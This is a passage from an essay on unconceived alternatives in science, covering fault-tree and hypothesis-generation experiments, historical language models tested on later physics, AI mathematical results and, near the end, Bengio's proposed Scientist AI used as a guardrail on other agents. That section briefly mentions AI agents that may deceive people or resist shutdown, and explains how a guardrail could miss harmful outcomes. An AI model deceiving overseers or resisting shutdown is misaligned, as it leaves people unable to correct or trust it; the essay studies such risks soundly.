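In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a possible failure down into its causes. College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. The instructions warned every group that the named branches were probably incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three psychologists, gives the instructions and the main figures.

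| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
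| Consistent figure for all other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Cutting branches off a diagram does not change why cars break down, so the students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch should have added those branches' 39 points to "all other problems". They added about 6, and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The students with the other short tree added about 15 of the 53 points they should have added. A second study found the same, and people who saw a short tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

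Slovic and colleagues also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen others saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave it 21.5%, but they should have given it 44.1% to be consistent with the first group. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems" and students with the same tree moved only 16%, though the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports a milder reading, because people in that study who knew more about the subject also adjusted too little but were less biased than people who knew less.

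### Trusting the list

The students may have had a good reason for their answers. The instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies", so a student could infer that anything left off was minor. If so, the students gave low figures because they trusted the experimenters, not because they failed to think of the ignition.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate this explanation, which they call credibility, from availability (people overlook causes that do not come to mind) and ambiguity (a cause could belong under more than one heading). They varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed which causes people could think of.

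Ambiguity would make the consistent figures in the table too strict a standard. A student whose tree had no battery branch might reasonably count a corroded battery terminal as a fault in the starting system, in which case she would have remembered the cause but put it under a different heading. The fault-tree results are therefore weaker evidence of forgotten possibilities than the size of the gaps suggests. Studies in which people drew up their own lists provide better evidence, because those people had no experimenter's headings to trust.

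### Lists that people made themselves

Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980), in *Hypothesis Generation*, summarise 14 experiments they ran at the University of Oklahoma for the US Navy's research office. In one, mechanics from the university's motor pool and undergraduates who said they knew something about cars read descriptions of faulty vehicles and suggested causes. The mechanics averaged 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. The experimenters combined everyone's lists and removed causes that contradicted the description, which left an average of 17.8 per problem. They estimated that each problem had about 21.5 possible causes on average, so the typical person had listed roughly one in six.

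A short list can still be good if it contains the most likely causes, and the experimenters could not tell how likely the missing causes were. But they could check people's confidence, because each person had estimated the probability that the true cause was on their own list. If two people are each 80% sure of lists that have nothing in common, they cannot both be right, because the total would be 160%. When the experimenters combined all the estimates in a similar way, the probabilities added up to 5.04 instead of 1.

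In another task, people read which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. Gettys and colleagues calculated each major's true probability from 166,858 of the university's enrolment records. They told people to ignore any major with a probability below 2%, so a perfect list would have contained the right one 88.9% of the time. Lists by third- and fourth-year students had a 47.7% chance of containing it, and lists by professional curriculum advisers had only a 50.6% chance.

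Then a computer suggested further majors that other people had associated with each course. After adding the suggestions they liked, the students reached 57.0% and the advisers 60.3%. Both groups had left out majors that they could recognise as plausible once they saw them.

People doing this task also gave too much probability to the majors on a list and too little to "all other hypotheses". The experimenters reduced the error by asking people to name some of the other majors, or by showing them a few. This suggests that people were overconfident partly because they had not thought of enough rivals. They may also have given too little weight to the evidence about rivals they already knew. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, showed with computer simulations that this alone would make people overconfident under quite general conditions. Naming the other majors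 might therefore have helped by making people take them seriously, as well as by reminding people that they existed.

### Why spelling out a possibility raises its probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They held that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When someone compares hypothesis A with hypothesis B, the judged probability of A is

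support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because the parts remind people of evidence that the general phrase did not.

The fault-tree figures show how large the effect can be. On the full tree, the battery, fuel and engine branches together got 53.3% and everything else got 46.8% (the figures add to more than 100% because of rounding). If the support for those three branches was also 53.3 when students saw them without the others, the support for "all other problems" must have been only about 8.7 to produce the students' answers. On that assumption, the same causes had more than five times as much support when the tree named them.

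This also explains another result in the 1978 paper, that people thought a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Tversky and Koehler found that such effects are weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, but the students judged frequencies, in failures per 100, and still showed a large effect.

At least one of the theory's predictions clearly fails. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to one, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below one in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The theory also takes support as given, so it does not explain which hypotheses come to mind.

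### A short random search

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, try to answer that question, and cite Stanford's unconceived alternatives as failures of the same kind. They suggest that people wander through the possibilities one at a time. From the current hypothesis, a person's mind proposes another. The chance of moving to it is

(prior × likelihood of the new hypothesis) ÷ (prior × likelihood of the current one)

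or certainty, if this comes to more than one. The person's probability for a hypothesis is the share of steps spent on it.

For example, the mechanic with the silent car thought the corroded cable fifteen times as probable as the flat battery. A search at the battery will always move to the cable when the cable comes up, but a search at the cable will move to the battery only one time in fifteen when the battery comes up. The method is practical because the mechanic never has to add up the probabilities of all the possible causes. If the search goes on long enough, the share of it spent on each cause approaches that cause's correct posterior probability. But if the mechanic stops before the immobiliser comes up, the immobiliser gets no probability, even though the search would certainly have moved there from the cable if it had come up.

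The result of a short search also depends on where it starts, which leads to a prediction that support theory does not make. Naming typical examples of a category should raise its judged probability, because the search starts at a good hypothesis and tends to stay there. Naming odd examples should lower it, because the search starts at a poor hypothesis, moves to almost any alternative proposed, and soon leaves the category.

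Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on 59 people recruited online. Participants imagined that a friend looking at a scene had named one object in it, such as a pillow. They had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the scene also contained, for example, an object beginning with A. Some questions added typical examples ("an armchair, an alarm clock, an apple or any other object") and others odd ones, such as an arch or an airplane. Typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, although the examples make no logical difference.

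The follow-up experiments gave mixed results. In one with 180 people and the same time limit, odd examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones had no detectable effect. Limiting people to 5 seconds or having them remember digits should have shortened their search and strengthened both effects. Under the 5-second limit, typical examples had a stronger effect on faster answers, but odd examples did not. Remembering digits strengthened only the effect of odd examples.

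Steven Sloman and colleagues also found in 2004 that typical examples generally do not raise estimates. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their original result differed because their participants had a time limit. That cannot explain why the effect was missing from their experiment with 180 people, who had the same limit as the original 59. The effect of odd examples is therefore better established than the effect of typical ones, at least in this task.

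In an experiment in Oklahoma, Gettys and colleagues also found that a starting suggestion influences what people propose. They asked people to identify a place that has unusual smells, opens only during business hours, and has visitors who stay only briefly. People told it might be a bakery were more likely to propose restaurants and flower shops. Those told it might be a dump were more likely to propose chemical plants and public toilets. When people were asked for a place that fitted the facts for a different reason, the bias almost disappeared in those who managed to think of one.

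Gettys and colleagues explain their results by poor recall. Dasgupta and colleagues object that people can also construct hypotheses they have never encountered, such as a new combination of diseases. But the search they describe can only reach combinations of things already in the space of possibilities. Their account could describe Weismann's oversight, since he had the ingredients of the idea he missed. It is less helpful for Le Verrier, who could not have reached curved spacetime through such a search.

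### From a few minutes to several decades

The same limitation applies to the experiments. Nearly every driver has heard of an ignition system, so a student who forgot about it had failed to recall a known cause, not to conceive of a new one. The participants also worked for minutes, without books or any chance to test their ideas, whereas a mechanic who could open the bonnet might soon have added to the list. Gettys and colleagues say they studied the first few seconds of coming up with a hypothesis, and that a scientist may spend months checking one against the data.

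They did test whether a group misses less than one person does, which bears on the objection that Stanford had shown only what individual scientists missed. In the task about majors, one person's list had a 33.5% chance of containing the right answer. The chance was 42.7% for four people who discussed the problem together, and 54.0% for the combined lists of four people who had worked alone. Discussion therefore produced less than half the improvement that came from combining separate lists.

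If the four people had missed majors independently, their combined list would have had about an 80% chance of containing the right one. The instruction to leave out unlikely majors accounts for only a little of the shortfall, so people must have tended to miss the same ones. Combined lists usually stopped improving at 15 to 20 people. A scientific community is far larger, but it may reach a similar plateau if its members share an education.

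Choosing more intelligent people might not help much. General intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to how well people generated hypotheses. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.51, was a test that asked them to think of unusual uses for household objects, such as a coat hanger.

These results give a reason to discount scientists' impression that they have considered everything plausible. People felt about as confident even when they had missed most of the possibilities, and experience with the subject did not correct this. But the experiments don't show how often a whole field overlooks a serious theory, because none of them followed a community that could test its ideas and learn from its mistakes over many years.

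Some engineering cases are closer to that. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. The designers had time, colleagues, test equipment and good reason to look for such a fault, but they discovered it after several early flights had failed. But Slovic and colleagues chose this case because it was a failure, so it has the same selection problem as Stanford's histories.

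## Tests of whether AI systems propose explanations people had missed

Physicists who know about relativity can't forget it, so psychologists can't test whether they would have thought of it in 1900. Programmers can come closer to such a test by training a language model, a program that learns to continue text from a huge number of examples, only on books and newspapers from before 1900. They can then ask it about problems that physicists solved later. If the model proposes the later theory, that theory could be reached from what was already in print.

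### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, ran this experiment in 2026 with a model named GPT-1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hla gave it four physics problems from the work that led to quantum theory and special and general relativity. The prompts described each problem and listed the assumptions that might be wrong.

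One of the problems was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light only releases more electrons, and the energy of each one depends on the light's frequency. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets. An electron that absorbs one packet leaves the metal with at most

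h × f − W

Here h is Planck's constant, f is the frequency, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. For potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, so an electron can leave with 0.8 electronvolts. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8 electronvolts, so red light releases no electrons, however bright it is.

In one answer, GPT-1900 proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, considers this close to the idea of light packets, but reports that the model failed in most cases and usually just imitated the language of old texts. Even this answer is weak evidence that the model came up with a new explanation. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model could have picked up the idea of separate pieces of light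 from its training text. Separate pulses also don't explain why red light fails to eject electrons unless the energy of a pulse depends on frequency. Finally, anyone who already knows the modern theory will notice a promising phrase among many poor answers.

Before Hla trained it further, the model preferred classical concepts to the ones that replaced them. The further training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. So the training indicated that accepted physics was wrong, and the prompts identified where. Le Verrier had no such help with Mercury. A modern language model also graded the answers, and it may have given higher scores to those that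 resembled the theories in its own training text.

A failure in this experiment is hard to interpret, because GPT-1900 is tiny by current standards and a better reasoner might have succeeded with the same books. A success would tell us more, but only if the training text contained no later physics. According to another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version trained on 22 billion tokens includes some text from after 1900. Hla also made a more strictly filtered version.

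### Talkie-1930 and leaks of later knowledge

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. The researchers want to know whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

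Their published tests are more modest. In one, they showed models of this kind some short programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. No library in 1930 held that program, so the model did go beyond the text it was trained on, but only slightly.

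Later knowledge also got into Talkie. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The version with 13 billion parameters also reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to misdated documents and to modern introductions or footnotes in old books. They built a filter to remove such text, but it missed some.

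Modern text that slips into the training data, such as a paragraph about photons in the notes to a Victorian physics book, would be harder to notice than a wrong president and would do more damage to a test of discovery. Post-training, which turns a model into a conversation partner, can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one version of Anthropic's model Claude to grade Talkie's answers during this stage and another to hold practice conversations with it. They accept that this inevitably made Talkie less like a product of 1930.

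They hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still describes the 13-billion-parameter version of Talkie as one of the largest historical models. It also warns against the cheaper method of telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date, because the model's later knowledge still affects its answers.

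Researchers have become better at looking for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test that asks models about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff date is a sign that later text leaked into its training data. A modern model chose the events and graded the answers, so the test mainly covers history that is well known today. It could miss a leaked copy of an obscure paper that anticipated a later theory.

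### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version of the experiment. Researchers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on other breakthroughs in the same way, for example by giving it only what physicists knew before 1905 and asking it to solve the problems that led to special relativity.

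The training cutoff affects what such a test can show. Einstein had the idea behind general relativity, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907 and soon published it, so it could be in the training data of a model trained on the physics journals of 1911. The model would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein several more years and the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann. Finding the mathematics would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not show that a model can come up with the original idea.

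Special relativity presents a similar difficulty. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had equations that relate measurements made at rest to those made while moving at speed v. One of them gives the time for the moving observer:

t′ = (t − v × x ÷ c²) ÷ √(1 − v² ÷ c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event as measured at rest, and c is the speed of light. Physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time that helped with calculations. Einstein took it to be the time a moving clock shows. A model trained on text up to 1905 might therefore already have the equation and have to propose only the new interpretation.

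*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a test of whether a language model can recognise such a reinterpretation. The test used an open model with 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. In each trial, the model had to pick the reinterpretation from two candidate explanations. Some trials gave the real names, and others replaced them with arbitrary labels but kept the figures for how well each candidate fitted the data.

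| Pair of explanations | Correct with names | Correct without names |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the names the model did no better than chance overall. The paper concludes that the model was recalling history rather than judging the explanations. This is plausible for quasicrystals, but accuracy fell most in the invented cases, which the model could not have read about, so the names must have contained some other hint. The 60 trials were only 12 repetitions of five questions, a narrow basis for conclusions about language models in general. Because the model was given both explanations, the trials tested its ability to weigh explanations rather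 than propose them.

Testing AI systems on material newer than their training data can also separate recall from reasoning. *InquiTree* (2026) compares how AI research agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, handle problems from scientific papers published before and after their training data ended. The agents did worse on the later papers.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

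Another way to avoid leaks is to train a model on numbers alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. The simulations followed Newton's law, in which two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force of

G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The model learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search didn't recover Newton's law. It produced different incorrect laws for different solar systems, as Zhang also reports.

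A model can predict orbits well without a general law because a planet on a nearly circular orbit stays at about the same distance from its star. Its path therefore reveals very little about how the force changes with distance. The model can extend each path as a curve without relating one planet to another. Newton used one formula for all the planets, the Moon and falling apples, so he could also predict the motion of objects he had not observed.

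The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the model had only 109 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models of the time, and that a much larger one might find the law. Vafa and colleagues also tested some well-known language models, which failed too, but several successors to those models have since been released.

The design of the model may matter as much as its size. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed how a similar model handled the data. When it treated positions as continuous quantities and trained on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler had. When it could use only the most recent positions, it had to compute each planet's acceleration and developed an internal representation of Newton's force. So an ordinary AI architecture can learn the law. But the researchers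 based the restriction to recent positions on their existing knowledge that a planet's next movement depends only on its current position and velocity. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to choose.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think that AI research in physics has moved away from this kind of discovery. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, predict extremely well but don't give anyone a theory. Their list of discoveries by people and by AI includes AI examples of new solutions and new equations, but only a question mark for AI under new mathematical frameworks. They suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as the orbit studies do. Such worlds prevent leaks, but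 the designer has to think of the laws first.

### Zahavy's argument about new axioms

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models fail to discover new theories because they are structurally incapable of abduction. He uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case and works out the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and invents an explanation for it. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction.

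Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to change it. Mercury's orbit was the exception, but Zahavy expects such a system would have kept the theory and proposed an extra planet, as Le Verrier did. Deduction could not have produced the new theory either, because it needs premises to start from. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's premises, and might even have found the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann for two years.

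Einstein got the crucial premise by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy thinks this depended on knowing what falling and acceleration feel like. Language models learn about these things only from text, so he recommends giving AI systems simulated environments where they can act and observe the results.

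Zahavy explains well why reducing prediction errors is not enough. His claim about structure is much harder to support, because Einstein's account of his own thinking shows only how one person found the premise. It doesn't rule out finding the premise from the written record alone, by noticing that gravity gives every object the same acceleration, as an accelerating box would. Zahavy also says that the puzzles in a well-known benchmark, ARC-AGI, require an abductive leap, since solvers have to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. Language models now solve many of those puzzles. He replies that the puzzles leave out physical simulation, but then the ability that models are said to lack is narrower than abduction.

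Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's box as part of a prompt, and the model still mostly failed to reach Einstein's conclusion. Zahavy would predict this failure, but anyone would also expect it from such a small model.

### Mathematical objects that nobody had found

The best evidence that AI systems can produce something experts had missed comes from mathematics. Zhang reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study, called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of trying every possibility. But the AI combined ideas from the existing literature.

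Two larger results followed before the end of the year. One concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces such as the cube, in any number of dimensions. Suppose that someone walks along the edges from one corner to another. In 1957 the American mathematician Warren Hirsch suggested that for a shape with n faces in d dimensions, this never needs more than

n − d

steps. An ordinary cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. A cube in 100 dimensions has 200 faces and more than a million trillion trillion corners, but 100 steps are always enough. The Spanish mathematician Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's conjecture in 2010 with a shape in 43 dimensions. Mathematicians could still hope that some polynomial, a formula such as n² × d, would always be large enough.

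Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the conjecture on 24 November. The disproof means that no polynomial bounds the number of edges in the shortest walk between two corners of a polyhedron.

The other result concerns operators, which are rules for transforming a space. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind, acting on the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Per Enflo had found operators that do not, but in a different kind of infinite-dimensional space.

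On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs such an operator for the original problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

These discoveries differ from the ones Stanford has in mind because mathematicians had already formulated the correct answer in both cases. A conjecture is either true or false, and they had considered both possibilities. They also knew what a counterexample would have to do. Darwin lacked the idea of a common-cause theory, whereas mathematicians had the idea of an operator with no invariant subspace but couldn't build one. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can find missing objects, but weaker evidence that it can find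 missing theories.

They do support the suspicion that a long, unsuccessful search can mislead people. Able mathematicians had looked for such an operator for decades without finding one, even though the construction fits in five pages. Anyone who took their failure as a sign that none existed would have been wrong. In Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger's terms, the failure to find an alternative mainly reflected the difficulty of the problem.

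### Checking a proof and checking a theory

Both results were checked by proof checkers, programs such as Lean that examine every step of a formal proof. This makes the outcome of a mathematical search much easier to judge. It may take a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, an AI can try thousands of unpromising constructions, and a checker can verify the successful one no matter how strange it looks or where it came from. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but this is far less work than finding the proof.

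A proof checker cannot verify a theory of nature. It could confirm that Einstein's equations imply an advance of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's perihelion, but not that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Only observations can test that, and they may come much later. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight in 1919, four years after Einstein completed his theory. Even if an AI system proposed a thousand theories in an afternoon, scientists would still have to test them.

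This also affects how developers can train AI. They can reward a model whenever a proof checker accepts its proof, and repeat this millions of times. For new theories, they need a substitute for that check, such as ratings from a panel of people or models. But raters may prefer familiar ideas, as the referees in Stanford's examples did.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes comparing an AI's research questions with the questions scientists later studied. This replaces raters' opinions with a record of events. It has the same drawback as Stanford's test for serious alternatives, because an excellent question that nobody took up would count as a failure. The protocol can control which documents the AI looks up, but it can't remove knowledge of later research that the model absorbed in training.

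### A disputed discovery in biology

Even when an AI's discovery is correct, it can be hard to say whether people had missed it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could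 not see them.

If any of the Copenhagen work influenced the search, this is the same problem as Roosevelt appearing in Talkie. If none did, the agents and the Copenhagen team reached the same result independently, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. That would be impressive, but the agents would not have found something everyone had missed. Also, the agents found a system in a database, and in early October nobody yet knew what it does. Explaining its function would be closer to the kind of discovery Stanford writes about.

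### How much the ideas differ

Running 950 agents at once helps most if they pursue different ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research proposals with those of computer science experts. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the model's ideas as more novel. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

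Repetition on this scale greatly reduces the value of a large search. Suppose each independent attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a valuable idea. The chance of getting that idea at least once is 98% with 4,000 attempts, but only 18% with 200.

In a follow-up study in 2025, Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers to carry out some of the proposals. Reviewers then lowered their scores, including those for novelty, much more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. An idea that seems new may be one that nobody has tried because it doesn't work.

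Using several different models helps less than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave many models the same open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Levine and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all modern models learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models that did. The models may therefore miss the same alternatives, like scientists who studied the same textbooks.

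The models in these studies are older than the ones that produced the mathematical results, and newer models may produce more varied ideas. Repetition also does less harm in mathematics, where one good idea among thousands of repetitive ones is enough, because a proof checker can identify it.

### Searching for alternatives on purpose

Most of these tests measure whether an AI can make a discovery. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky (2020) propose using machine learning more specifically, to search for unconceived alternatives to theories that scientists already accept. The models would explore the possibilities that the existing evidence leaves open, and scientists would interpret the results. The search would use adversarial methods, in which one part of a system looks for weaknesses in another.

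A theory that survived such a search would have beaten more rivals than its supporters could think of unaided. Spelda and Stritecky therefore see unconceived alternatives as a way to strengthen scientific realism, whereas Stanford uses them to argue against it. But realists would have to commit themselves less to particular theories and more to claims about which possibilities the evidence allows.

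The proposal is sensible, but a machine's failure to find an alternative can mislead people just as their own failure can. A model trained on today's data and papers may divide up the possibilities the same way as the scientists who produced them. A machine that combined the energy sources known in 1862 would have helped Kelvin little.

Researchers could measure how often an AI system misses explanations by hiding known theories from it and seeing whether it recovers them. Psychologists did something similar when they removed the ignition system from a list of reasons why a car won't start. If the system regularly recovered hidden theories from different fields, scientists would have some reason to trust it when it found no rival to a current theory. But people would already have thought of all the hidden theories, and the system might still do worse with theories that people find hardest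 to imagine.

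## Missing explanations in a Scientist AI's world model

An AI system that only suggests theories to scientists can miss one without doing much harm, because the scientists still decide what to believe. A missed theory could do more harm if engineers use the system's theories to decide whether another AI may act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, Scientist AI, that could be used this way.

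Scientist AI is a proposed response to the worry that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, may deceive people or resist being shut down. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are more probable given the data. Its inference machine answers questions by taking the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Computing that average over every possible theory is infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

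The system could also act as a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues' term for a check on another agent's actions. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Averaging helps when two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts harm, because ordinary training may settle on the other, whereas an average includes both. But the average can include only theories that a person or an AI has proposed.

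### How a generative flow network samples theories

Bengio and colleagues suggest generating theories with a generative flow network, a neural network that learns to build objects piece by piece. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) uses these networks to propose causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables affect which. Just ten variables allow more than four million trillion possible graphs, so a program that tried a billion of them would cover about one in four billion.

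The network works like a set of branching pipes that carry water from one source to an outlet for each complete theory. Training adjusts the branches until the flow at each outlet equals the theory's prior times its likelihood. A drop of water then reaches each outlet with a probability equal to that theory's posterior. The network also learns the total flow, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule.

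The mechanic's silent car makes a small example. Suppose the network first chooses between a faulty component and a faulty circuit, and then names the fault. With the immobiliser on the list, it should learn these probabilities:

| Cause | Prior × likelihood | First choice | Second choice | Chance of building it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.0054 | Component, 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Dead starter motor | 0.0054 | Component, 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
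| Corroded cable | 0.0810 | Circuit, 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Faulty immobiliser | 0.0900 | Circuit, 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In a common version of the method, called trajectory balance, training goes as follows:

1. The network starts with arbitrary probabilities for its choices and an arbitrary estimate, Z, of the total flow.
2. It makes one choice after another until it has built a complete theory.
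3. A program calculates that theory's prior times its likelihood.
4. The program then calculates the error, where P is the probability that the network gave to the whole series of choices:

[ln(Z × P) − ln(prior × likelihood)]²

5. It adjusts Z and the network slightly to reduce the error, and starts again with another theory.

If the network can build the same theory in several ways, for example by adding a graph's arrows in different orders, an extra term divides the theory's flow among those ways. When the error is zero for every possible theory, the network samples theories exactly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues stress that more computing brings the network closer to this one correct solution.

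The program calculates errors only for theories it already has. Suppose the network has learned the right proportions for the battery, starter and cable theories, but builds the immobiliser theory only once in a million attempts. Its errors for the first three are practically zero. Its error for the immobiliser theory would be about 190, but training would look finished until the network built that theory and the program calculated the error, which would take a million attempts on average.

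Bengio and colleagues describe this problem themselves, comparing the network to a blind person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can use the mountains already found to guess where to look, but can't be sure there are no others without visiting every spot. They say scientific knowledge is always provisional for the same reason, which is close to Stanford's view of eliminative inference.

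Bengio and colleagues propose to remedy this by giving the system every existing human theory. Generative flow networks suit this well because engineers can train them on theories from any source. If someone added the immobiliser, the network could soon learn its proper weight. But they accept that this does not guarantee that the system will find better theories than people already have, and they say that researchers have so far tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

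### LawZero's change of design

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, revised the design in 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes ideas freely and an estimator that judges them neutrally. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the Explainer and the Predictor. In the 2025 design, the generator's sampling determined how much weight a theory got, whereas in the new one the Explainer only suggests statements worth considering and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

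Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, and the Predictor answers directly with 2%. The Explainer then suggests that the drug may block an enzyme the liver needs. The Predictor gives this a 20% chance of being true, and puts the chance of damage at 30% if it is true and 1% if it isn't. The new answer is

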